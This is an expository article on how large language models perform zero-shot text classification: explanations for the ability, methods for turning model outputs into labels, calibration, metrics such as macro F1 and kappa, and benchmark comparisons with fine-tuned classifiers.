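# Zero-shot classification by large language models: how it is measured and what explains it

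## What zero-shot classification means and four explanations for it

In zero-shot classification, a model assigns texts to categories using only the category names or a written instruction. The prompt contains no labelled examples, and the model has not been fine-tuned on the task. Suppose a large language model receives a film review that praises the photography and complains about everything else, followed by the question "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" The model answers "negative". The question is a sample instruction from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021).

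Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word of ordinary text, which does not obviously prepare it to sort reviews. Researchers have proposed four explanations for why it can sort them anyway. The explanations differ mainly on which part of training produces this ability.

### Text classification and the stages of training

*BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), a benchmark paper on zero-shot classifiers, defines text classification as assigning one or more predefined labels to a text based on its content. The labels might be news topics, the intentions behind messages to a bank, or the emotions in a conversation.

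Traditionally, researchers build a classifier by having people label a set of texts, training an algorithm to map texts to labels, and checking the result on texts that the algorithm has not seen. Wankmüller (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis*, describes the aim as imitating human coders as closely as possible, so the hand-labelled examples determine what counts as, say, populism. Older algorithms work from a table of word counts in which every word is a separate dimension, so "excellent" is as far from "outstanding" as it is from "terrible". Such a classifier can learn about "excellent" only from the labelled examples. Neural networks with no earlier training need many labelled examples, and Wankmüller cites a 2016 rule of thumb of about 5,000 per category.

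Pretraining reduced that need. It is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the word that comes next. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) gives the example of "The food was", after which a good model assigns high probabilities to "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". The training penalty for each word, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that came next. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

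Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled examples of one task, which changes the model's weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that this usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. The result is a fine-tuned classifier, usually a small model that performs only that task.

Instruction tuning also uses labelled data, but from many tasks at once, with each example written as an instruction and the desired answer. Wei and colleagues started from a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and 62 public datasets. For each dataset they wrote ten instruction templates by hand. A few templates reversed the task, such as asking the model to write a film review rather than classify its sentiment. They called the tuned model FLAN.

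### From "dataless" classification to GPT-3

Classification from label names is older than large language models. Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), in *Importance of Semantic Representation*, called it "dataless classification". They observed that people can sort documents under named headings without training because they know what the names mean. Their program used Wikipedia as a substitute for that knowledge. For each word in a text, it found the articles containing the word and weighted them by how characteristic the word was of each article. It then combined the results for all the words into one list of weighted articles representing the text. The program did the same for each label name and picked the label whose list was closest to the document's. A post about gun laws could therefore be labeled "American politics" without containing either word.

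The method averaged 85.29% accuracy on ten two-way problems built from posts to online newsgroups, and 88.62% on twenty from the question site Yahoo! Answers. A simple statistical classifier trained on ten labelled examples reached 71.71% and 84.34%; with a hundred examples it reached 92.41% and 94.37%. The problems were easy for people, such as telling motorcycles from Microsoft Windows. The researchers had also rewritten cryptic label names, changing "mac" to "macintosh apple", so the wording of the label was already part of the method in 2008.

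The name "zero-shot" appeared a year later, as a play on "one-shot learning", which means learning a category from a single example. In *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) argued that most work under that name was only partly zero-shot, because researchers trained a classifier on some of the labels in a set and then tested it on the whole set. Yin and colleagues called this the restrictive definition and proposed a "wild" one, under which the classifier never sees labelled data for any label it has to assign.

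To meet the stricter definition, they turned classification into textual entailment, the task of judging whether one text implies another. The document is the premise, and each label becomes a hypothesis, such as "this text is about sports". A model trained on general entailment data then decides which hypotheses follow. Their best combination of models, which used no labelled data from the target tasks, classified 45.7% of documents correctly across ten Yahoo topics, where always choosing one topic gets 10%. The 2008 method got 28.6% on the same topics, so its earlier figures probably depended a lot on having only two categories to choose between.

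The benchmark also shows why the choice of definition matters. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a widely used pretrained model, on labelled examples of five of the ten topics. The model scored 72.6% on documents from those five topics and 44.3% on the other five. Reporting only the combined score would hide most of the difficulty of classifying topics that had no labelled examples in training.

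Earlier in 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word on 8 million web pages. The announcement used "zero-shot" in a simpler sense, to describe only tests on tasks whose own data was not used in training. The researchers wrote a suitable prompt and looked at how the model continued it, with no entailment step or matching of label names.

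In their work on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Brown and colleagues redefined zero-shot by what the prompt contains. A few-shot prompt includes several worked examples, typically 10 to 100, while a zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples. In a footnote, they acknowledged that the phrase "zero-shot transfer" was ambiguous, and said that their terms didn't specify whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. They found that zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size.

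### Three meanings of one word

A zero-shot result can mean that the *classes* were unseen in training, as when a classifier trained on labelled examples of sports and business has to identify texts about health. It can mean that the *task* was unseen, with no labelled examples of it anywhere in training. Or it can mean only that the *prompt* contained no examples, whatever the model saw in training. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, define zero-shot evaluation by the unseen task and note that most recent work has dropped the definition by unseen classes.

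FLAN shows that a prompt can contain no examples even when the model has been trained on the task. Wei and colleagues grouped their 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. To test FLAN on natural language inference (another name for entailment) as an unseen task, they tuned a version without any of the inference datasets. That version was still trained on sentiment analysis. If it is given the film review from the opening with only the question, the prompt is zero-shot by Brown and colleagues' standard. But the task is not unseen, because the model has been trained on labelled reviews with instructions of this kind.

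Wei and colleagues knew this and tuned a separate version of their model for each cluster they tested. People who download a finished model get one version, trained on whatever data its makers chose. Li and Flanigan searched the instruction data of Alpaca, a small open model, and found eight examples of the same task as SST-2, a standard test of sentiment in film reviews. Eight is a small number, but Alpaca's SST-2 score from an instruction alone would normally still be reported as zero-shot.

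Papers still mix these meanings. Aarab introduces zero-shot classification as the prediction of labels not observed in training, but the working rule, given in a footnote, is that no examples from the benchmark's tasks were used for fine-tuning or model selection. Aarab concedes there that some models' pretraining text may include the public datasets. The rule is reasonable because outsiders can rarely search a large model's pretraining text, but it means that a good zero-shot score alone is little evidence of where the ability came from.

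### Four explanations

**Sentence completion.** Saunshi and colleagues hypothesise that the classification tasks people care about can be rewritten as sentence completion. A model that predicts words well would then classify well as a by-product. Their example is again a film review. One could compare the probability that a smiling emoticon comes next with the probability of a frowning one, and call the review positive if the smile is likelier. The trouble is that after a finished review the likeliest next words are ones like "The", which start a new sentence and reveal nothing. So one appends "This movie is" and looks at the adjectives. In symbols, the verdict is the sign of

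Σ v(w) · p(w | review + "This movie is"),

where p is the model's probability for the word w, and v(w) is a weight: positive for words such as "good", negative for words such as "boring", zero for almost everything else. For news articles the added words could be "This article is about". Saunshi and colleagues prove that a model close to the best possible next-word predictor must do well on tasks of this form. Their theorem allows the weights to be fitted to labelled data, whereas in true zero-shot use a person fixes them in advance by choosing the label words.

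**Task inference.** In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, Radford, Wu and colleagues argue that a general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same review might need a verdict, a summary or a translation. Ordinary language can state the task along with the input, and web text contains many examples of people performing tasks in passing. The paper lists sentences from the training data in which a writer quotes a French phrase and then explains it in English. Radford and colleagues speculate that a large enough model will learn to "infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in natural language sequences", since doing so helps it predict the text. On this view, the instruction about the film review works because it identifies which of many familiar tasks is under way.

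Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. In their setting a hidden "concept" lies behind every document, such as the pattern of a short biography, which runs from name to nationality to occupation. The model's prediction is then

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

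The prediction is an average of the answers that each possible concept behind the prompt would give, weighted by how probable the concept is given the prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", most of the weight goes to the biography pattern, so the answer is "Polish". The proof covers prompts with examples, and it guarantees optimal answers as the number of examples grows without limit. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, so the instruction and the text must be enough to identify the concept. The formula expresses the idea well for zero-shot classification but proves little about it.

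**Instruction tuning.** Wei and colleagues reason that a model trained with supervision on many tasks described in instructions will learn to follow instructions in general, including for tasks it has not seen. Radford and colleagues had explained zero-shot ability as a side effect of implicit tasks in web text. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) asked whether explicit training on many tasks could instead produce it on purpose. Wei's and Webson's groups both started with a pretrained model, and neither argues that pretraining is unnecessary. Neither paper goes as far as claiming that the ability comes *mainly* from explicit training on other labelled tasks.

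**Exposure.** Li and Flanigan suspect that much of the success comes from models having seen the test, or labelled examples of its task, in their training text. They call the latter task contamination. In a weaker form of exposure, the training text may contain items that match the test items in content but not in wording. Exposure explains the measured score more than the ability. It can account for a model's score on a benchmark even if the same model can also classify unpublished reviews.

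### Where the explanations part ways

The most direct test of exposure uses the release dates of datasets. If high scores come from having seen the test, they should fall towards the majority baseline (the score from giving every text the most common label) on datasets released after a model's training cutoff, the date at which collection of its training text stopped. The other three explanations do not predict this drop. Li and Flanigan raise two difficulties with the test. Newer datasets might be harder, though in their collection the accuracy of fine-tuned models showed no relation to release year (R² = 0.001). A model may also have seen a dataset before its release. The creators of one financial dataset had tried it on GPT-3 models before publishing it, and OpenAI may have used their inputs for later training. The test also cannot rule out earlier training on the same task. Labelled film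 reviews, for example, have been online for decades, and a model that learned the task from them could score well on a new set of reviews even though memorised answers would not help.

One way to test the instruction-tuning explanation is to compare two copies of the same pretrained model, only one of which has been instruction-tuned. If the explanation is right, the tuned copy should do much better on types of task that its tuning left out. Tuning on more tasks should also make up for a smaller model. *ZeroPrompt* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports something like this, finding that model size mattered less when models were trained on 1,000 tasks. The sentence-completion explanation gives no reason to expect this effect, since training on more tasks need not make a model better at predicting ordinary text.

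If classification is next-word prediction, an instruction should add little once the prompt already reads like an unfinished sentence. Wei and colleagues found this on seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks, where FLAN beat the untuned model on only three. The same explanation implies that models with equal next-word loss should classify about equally well. But Xie and colleagues found that, on a small artificial language, larger models made better use of prompts even when their pretraining loss was the same. Because those prompts contained examples and the language was so simple, the result gives a reason to doubt the explanation but doesn't refute it.

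Sentence completion requires only coherent training text, in which people who complain about a film go on to call it dull, whereas task inference requires text in which somebody performs the task, such as reviews that end in an explicit verdict or a star rating. If task inference is correct, removing only those passages should make zero-shot labelling worse, even for a model that still predicts the remaining text equally well.

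The four explanations are compatible, and all of them could account for part of FLAN's answer to the question about the review. FLAN learned to predict words in web documents that surely include people rating things. It was then trained on dozens of labelled tasks, some of which use public film reviews that may also have been in its pretraining text. Webson and colleagues make the distinction between implicit and explicit training even less clear. They point to web pages that consist of trivia questions with their answers, which are effectively labelled training data, and suspect that such material plays a large role in zero-shot ability. Experiments might be able to determine how much each source contributes to a given score, and the shares may well differ between a film review and a newly invented category.

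## How a model's output is turned into a label and a score

Given a film review, a language model produces a probability for each of the tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. A researcher has to decide how to turn those probabilities into a label such as "positive" or "negative". Researchers do this in several ways, and the choice can change a model's score even when its weights and the prompt stay the same.

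### Comparing label-token probabilities

The most direct method reads the probabilities at the point where the answer should begin. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, describe the steps. The researcher runs the prompt through the model once and takes the raw scores, called logits, that the network gives to every possible next token. The softmax function converts the logits v into probabilities that sum to one:

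p(token i) = exp(v_i) / Σ_j exp(v_j).

The researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to the label tokens, which stand for the categories, and picks the most likely one. If "positive" has a probability of 0.004 and "negative" has 0.006, a review gets the label "negative", even though the model has put 99% of its probability on other words.

Many labels are longer than one token, and the probability of such a label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, so longer labels tend to score lower. Length normalisation offsets this by averaging the tokens' log probabilities instead of adding them. Holtzman, West and colleagues report in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that this method had become standard because it performed better, though earlier work offered little explanation of why.

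Option letters avoid the length problem. In Aarab's benchmark, the prompt for large language models lists the label descriptions as options A, B and so on, and ends with "The correct option is letter". The softmax then runs over only the letters' logits. But letters can introduce their own bias. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-3 gave A the highest probability under both orderings of the same list.

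All of this requires access to the probabilities, which commercial services often restrict. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, note that Google's Gemini did not show them at the time of writing and that ChatGPT showed only the five most likely tokens at each position. They also warn that the first token may be part of a preliminary comment rather than the answer.

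### Parsing generated text

The alternative is to let the model write and then search its output for a label. Pecher and colleagues let each model write up to 50 tokens and used string matching to find the possible labels. If exactly one appeared in the output, they assigned it to the input; otherwise, they assigned no label.

String matching makes obvious mistakes. The reply "This review is not positive" contains exactly one label, the wrong one, and "The reviewer hated it" contains none, though the intended label is clear. Pecher and colleagues accept that their rule may underestimate the models, but chose it because a second language model reading the replies could add its own biases. *Promptception* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, uses a pattern match to find a valid option letter and has GPT-4o mini read only the replies in which the match fails.

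A stricter prompt makes the output easier to parse, but telling the model to answer with a single word also stops it from reasoning in writing first. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a fundamental trade-off in multiple-choice testing.

Parsing and probability scoring can give very different results for the same prompt. Pecher and colleagues found that with minimal prompts, which included no instruction and no list of labels, parsed answers often did no better than random guessing. The models continued the text instead of classifying it, for instance by writing more of a film review. Probability scoring still produced a label for every item, because the label tokens had probabilities regardless of what the model wrote.

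### Entailment, embeddings and rerankers

Three other kinds of model score how well a text matches each label, and the best match becomes the predicted label. Aarab gives all of them the same label descriptions, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive".

An entailment model of the kind Yin and colleagues proposed reads the text and one label description together. In one of Aarab's versions it produces three logits, for entailment, neutrality and contradiction, and the label's score is

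s = ℓ_ent − log(exp(ℓ_neut) + exp(ℓ_contra)).

The score is the log-odds that the text entails the description. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a score of about 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67.

An embedding model converts the text and each label description separately into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them:

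cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

This is close to what Chang and colleagues did in 2008, but with learned vectors instead of weighted lists of Wikipedia articles. Because the model processes the text and the label separately, a researcher can compute the label vectors once and reuse them for every text.

A reranker comes from search engines, where it reorders a list of documents by their relevance to a query. Aarab uses the text as the query and each label description as a document. One of these models, Qwen3-Reranker, receives an instruction to judge whether the document meets the requirements and to answer only "yes" or "no". Its score for a label is

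p_yes = exp(v_yes) / (exp(v_yes) + exp(v_no)).

The reranker scores each label independently of the others, so it can give a high score to several labels or to none. It also needs a separate run for every pair of text and label, as an entailment model does. For a set of bank messages with 77 possible intentions, that means 77 runs per message, while the option-letter prompt needs one.

### When the answer fits no label

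A parser can return a result showing that it found no valid answer in a reply. *xFinder* (2024), which trains a model to extract answers from generated text, includes "[No valid answer]" as an outcome. The researcher must then decide how to count such replies. Suppose a model labels 400 of 500 texts correctly and 50 incorrectly, and gives no usable answer for the other 50. Its accuracy is 80% if those 50 count as errors and 89% if the researcher drops them. Dropping them is hard to justify, since a model may well fail to answer on the most difficult texts.

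Methods that pick the highest-scoring label never report a failure, because some label always scores highest. Guo and colleagues show how this can hide a failure. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice reading question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would answer correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. In one example, the model Qwen3-4B put nearly all its probability on "A" as the next token, and about five parts in a trillion on the five numbers together. The scoring method read only this first position and still returned a forecast. When allowed to continue, the model wrote "A" and then, on a new line, "50", because it had answered the quoted question before making the forecast.

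Those forecasts were no better than guessing. Guo and colleagues measured them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a question the reader got right) receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the average AUC over three Qwen3 models was 0.49. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the average rose to 0.62. Text classification may have the same problem when the texts contain questions or instructions, as exam papers and customer messages do.

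One can check for this by adding up the probabilities of all the permitted labels. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, call this total the "probability mass on answer choices". Guo and colleagues treat a median below 0.5 as a warning sign. Pecher and colleagues found individual label probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹ with minimal prompts, and described decisions based on them as more or less random.

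However, tiny probabilities can still carry information in their ratio. Guo and colleagues also examined lm-polygraph, a software library that asks a model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability of the word "True". On 500 trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ on each of the three Qwen3 models. The probability of "True" alone did not separate right answers from wrong ones (average AUC 0.47), but the probability of "True" relative to "False" did (0.86). The reader forecasts had also used relative probabilities and were still no better than chance, so a low total doesn't show whether the labels are accurate, and someone has to check them against known answers.

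A high total probability on the permitted answers can also be misleading. Guo and colleagues tested a summary-grading prompt that ended without a space before the answer. Adding a space before each of the five permitted grades raised their total probability on Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.99. But all five grades then began with the same token, the space, so a method that read only the first token gave them identical scores.

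### Why raw label probabilities mislead

Even when the model is about to give one of the labels, some labels start with an advantage. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested GPT-3 on DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries divided equally among 14 categories. The model chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the categories, the frequency of a label's name in ordinary text correlated at 0.67 with how often GPT-3 chose it. Zhao and colleagues call this common token bias.

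Without the text to classify, a model can give the highest probability to a label that is rarely correct. Holtzman and colleagues removed the text from an entailment test with three possible labels and kept only the end of the prompt. For GPT-3 models of all four sizes, the most likely label was correct for only 8.9% of the items.

Synonyms cause a different problem. A model's probabilities must sum to one over everything it could write, so wordings with the same meaning take probability from each other. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In their example, the model is asked what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" can then score lower than "puddle", even though the model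 has in effect given the right answer. For the film review, "good", "great" and "favourable" may all take probability from "positive".

The formula from Saunshi and colleagues avoids part of this problem by adding up the weighted probabilities of many adjectives. Label-token scoring is the special case in which one word has weight +1, another has −1, and the rest have 0.

Holtzman and colleagues tested how much this competition matters using questions about causes, such as whether a bar closed because "it was crowded" or because "it was 3 AM". In a flipped version, they put each cause first and measured the probability of the same words, "the bar closed", after it, so the options no longer competed with their own synonyms. In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20, making the answer roughly 55 times less likely. In the flipped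 version, both wordings scored about −12.

The overall scores support the explanation less well than Holtzman and colleagues suggest, although the example is convincing. By raw probability, the four GPT-3 models scored 68.4%, 75.8%, 79.2% and 85.2% on the original questions, and 68.4%, 76.8%, 79.0% and 83.6% on the flipped ones. If competition between synonyms had lowered the raw scores, removing it should have raised them noticeably. The flipped sentences were probably less natural, as the researchers point out, and this may have hidden a gain.

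Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when synonyms cannot matter at all. The probability outside the listed labels must be smaller than the gap between the top two:

1 − Σ P(label) < P(top label) − P(second label).

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left over. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined total would be 0.45, still less than "whirlpool bath". For the film review, the two labels have probabilities of 0.004 and 0.006, so 0.99 is left over and synonyms could easily reverse the gap of 0.002. Listing the options in the prompt usually makes their total probability much higher, so synonyms matter less.

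### Correcting the probabilities

Zhao and colleagues proposed measuring the model's preference with an input that has no content and then dividing it out, which they call contextual calibration. Let p be the label probabilities for the real text, rescaled to sum to one, and let p_cf be the same quantities for a content-free input such as "N/A". The corrected scores are

q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0.

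Multiplying by W divides each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input. The softmax does not change which score is highest, so the predicted label is the one with the largest p/p_cf. For the film review, with an empty review as the content-free input, the calculation is as follows.

| | "positive" | "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the review | 0.004 | 0.006 |
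| Rescaled to sum to one | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probability with an empty review | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Rescaled to sum to one | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| First rescaled value divided by the second | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Result rescaled to sum to one | 0.67 | 0.33 |

"Negative" has the higher raw probability, but "positive" ranks higher after the correction because the review doubled the unscaled probability of "positive" and did not change that of "negative".

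Holtzman and colleagues use a similar division, which they call domain conditional pointwise mutual information:

score(label) = P(label | prompt with the text) / P(label | domain string).

The domain string is a short phrase, usually the end of the prompt, indicating the kind of answer expected. For the questions about causes, it is the word "because". If the prompt with an empty review serves as the domain string, the scores are 0.004/0.002 = 2 for "positive" and 0.006/0.006 = 1 for "negative", the same two-to-one ratio as before. The two corrections always agree on the ranking when they use the same blank input, because rescaling multiplies every label's score by the same constant. In practice the inputs differ, since Zhao and colleagues average over "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a masked word. Holtzman and colleagues' version also works directly when each question has its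 own set of answers.

Both corrections depend on the blank input being neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes an exception in an entailment task that pairs a question with a sentence. Putting "N/A" in both places makes them identical, so the model assigns "entailment" a higher probability. Dividing by that probability would lower the score for "entailment" to correct a bias that the model may not have on real texts.

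Contextual calibration also assumes that every label should be equally likely when there is no evidence. That suits a test with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. If 90% of the reviews are negative, some initial preference for "negative" is correct, and removing it can reduce accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that division also lowers an answer's score if it suits many questions. They found that the correction by Holtzman and colleagues helped when the prompt did not list the options, but generally reduced accuracy for models that did better with the list.

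### Accuracy, F1 and agreement beyond chance

Once every text has a label, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of labels that match the reference labels, which usually come from people. Accuracy means little unless it is compared with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the largest GPT-3 model scored 62.5% by raw probability in tests by Holtzman and colleagues, only 0.3 percentage points above the majority baseline of 62.2%.

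F1 is a score for one class at a time. It combines precision, the share of texts given the label that deserve it, with recall, the share of texts deserving the label that get it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose 90% of comments are harmless and 10% are hateful, and a classifier calls everything harmless. Its accuracy is 90%. For the harmless class, precision is 0.9 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.947. For the hateful class, F1 is zero because the classifier finds no hateful comments. Macro F1 is therefore about 0.47.

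Aarab's results include a similar real case. On a test for sexist content, BERT without further training reached an accuracy of 0.91 but a macro F1 of only 0.48. The larger version of Qwen3-Reranker had a lower accuracy, 0.82, but a higher macro F1, 0.64. BERT is the better classifier by accuracy and the reranker is better by macro F1, but the reranker should be the better choice for finding sexist content.

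Chance-corrected agreement takes a different approach. Two coders who both call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time even if neither reads the comments. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar of these measures, subtracts the agreement expected from how often each coder uses each label:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the expected agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea but works from disagreements, and it can handle more than two coders and missing labels. Social scientists use both measures to compare human coders with each other, so the same number can show whether a model agrees with a person as well as another person would.

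Two classifiers with the same accuracy can differ greatly on the other metrics. If 50 of 500 comments are hateful, a classifier that labels every comment harmless is 90% accurate. So is one that correctly flags 30 of the hateful comments and wrongly flags 30 harmless ones.

| | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything harmless | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Finds 30 of 50, with 30 false alarms | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

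### Sampling error in a test of 500 items

A test set is a sample of the texts a researcher cares about, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. For an accuracy p measured on n items, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

An accuracy of 80% on 500 items has a 95% margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

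If two models score 80% and 83% on separate samples of 500 texts, the margin of error on the difference is 4.8 points, so the two could easily be equally good. Using the same 500 texts for both usually reduces the margin, because only the texts that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If the higher-scoring model is right on 25 of those texts and the other is right on 10, the margin falls to about 2.3 points, and the 3-point difference is probably real. Thelwall and Yang suspect that sampling error is one reason studies disagree about which models and prompts classify best.

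Scores for rare classes are much less certain. A classifier that finds 30 of 50 hateful comments has a recall of 60%, with a margin of error of nearly 14 points, and this uncertainty carries over into macro F1. Macro F1 has no equally simple formula for its uncertainty, so researchers often use the bootstrap, drawing many new samples of the same size from the test items, with repeats allowed, to see how much the score varies. Guo and colleagues did this 20,000 times for the AUC of their reader forecasts on 240 passages, and the interval for the original average of 0.49 ran from 0.44 to 0.55. These intervals don't include any variation that would come from wording the prompt differently, because they cover only the choice of test items.

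## Benchmark comparisons with other classifiers

An accuracy of 80% can be excellent or poor, depending on what other methods score on the same texts. Prompted language models now do well against both other zero-shot methods and fine-tuned classifiers, but their results vary much more between tasks than an average suggests.

### Other methods that need no labelled examples

Aarab compared 38 models on the 22 English datasets of the BTZSC benchmark. The benchmark classes eleven datasets as topic, six as sentiment, three as intent and two as emotion. Each has between 2 and 77 labels. Average text length ranges from 8 tokens, for requests to a digital assistant, to 293, for film reviews. The models are eleven entailment models, eleven embedding models, six rerankers, seven instruction-tuned language models and, as a baseline, three BERT-type models with no further training. The table gives macro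 F1 for the model with the highest average in each group.

| | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of datasets | 11 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 22 |
| BERT-large (baseline) | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large (entailment) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| GTE-large (embedding) | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-Nemo (language model) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
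| Qwen3-Reranker-8B (reranker) | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The reranker scored highest overall, ahead of Mistral-Nemo, the largest model tested, with 12 billion parameters. On sentiment, even the entailment version of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT with roughly 300 million parameters, scored higher than Mistral-Nemo. Emotion was hard for all 38 models, and none averaged more than 0.51 on it.

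The last column is an average over datasets, half of which are topic datasets. If the four task types counted equally, the reranker would still lead with 0.69, but Mistral-Nemo would fall to 0.59, level with GTE-large and slightly below the best embedding models, at 0.61. Mistral-Nemo's lead over GTE-large comes entirely from the topic datasets. Only four of these eleven datasets clearly sort texts by subject, while six test for some form of offensive or toxic comment.

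Some of the low scores may reflect the scoring method more than the model. Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, two small language models, averaged 0.46 and 0.49 on sentiment. Nearly all of those datasets have two labels, and random guessing gets about 0.5 when the labels are balanced. Qwen3-4B, which is about the same size, scored 0.88. Aarab concludes that base design and the quality of instruction tuning matter more than size at this scale. That may be right, but Aarab scored the language models by the probabilities of option letters, and a strong preference for one letter would also give a score near or below 0.5. Changing the order of the options, or reading the models' written answers, would help show whether letter preference caused the low scores.

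The ranking seems fairly stable. Aarab repeated the comparison on eight English classification tasks from MTEB, a benchmark designed for embedding models. About 85% of pairs of models came out in the same order in both rankings (Kendall's tau = 0.69).

BTZSC includes no frontier model because Aarab limited it to 12 billion parameters to focus on models that run quickly and cheaply. The score of 0.67 therefore applies to small language models, and larger ones may score higher. Aarab also excluded models whose makers list the benchmark's datasets as labelled training data, but this cannot rule out contamination.

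### Classifiers trained on the task

In 2024 the evidence seemed to favour small fine-tuned models. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compared fine-tuned BERT-type models with ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Claude Opus, which were given only instructions. With a moderate amount of training data, the fine-tuned models did better in all four applications tested.

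Some newer models have outranked fine-tuned classifiers. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, compared nine prompted models with fine-tuned BERT-type models. They used 14 test sets in English and five South Slavic languages, covering sentiment in parliamentary speeches, topics in speeches and news articles, and the genre of web pages. The prompts described the task and briefly defined the labels. GPT-5's average rank across the test sets was 2.3 among the ten competitors, followed by GPT-4o at 2.4, the fine-tuned classifiers at 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 3.5. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which belongs to the oldest generation that Bucher and Martini tested, averaged 8.8.

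The prompted models did best on sentiment. Only GPT-3.5-Turbo and a small DeepSeek model consistently scored below the fine-tuned sentiment classifier, which was trained on 13,000 labelled examples in seven languages. Macro F1 on sentiment was only 2 to 7 points lower in the South Slavic languages than in English, even though the prompts were in English and some of the models do not officially support those languages.

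The prompted models had their clearest success on the sentiment test sets, which were also the only public ones. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues kept the others off the open web so that they would not end up in training data. The sentiment sets could easily have been in the models' training text, but this is unlikely to fully explain the models' success, because the best prompted models also matched or came close to the fine-tuned classifiers on the private topic sets.

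Recent prompted models also classify arguments well. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models up to GPT-5.2 on two public collections. UKP contains sentences on eight controversial subjects, such as nuclear energy and school uniforms, and a model has to decide whether each sentence argues for the subject, argues against it or makes no argument. Args.me contains arguments from debate websites, each paired with a thesis that it supports or opposes.

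Pietroń and colleagues wrote four prompts for the same task. Two asked for the answer in words and two for a single letter, with one short and one detailed prompt in each pair. Accuracy averaged over the four is more reliable than the score of one prompt that happened to work well. GPT-5.2 averaged 78.0% on UKP and 91.9% on Args.me, while the open model gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, averaged 76.1% and 86.2%.

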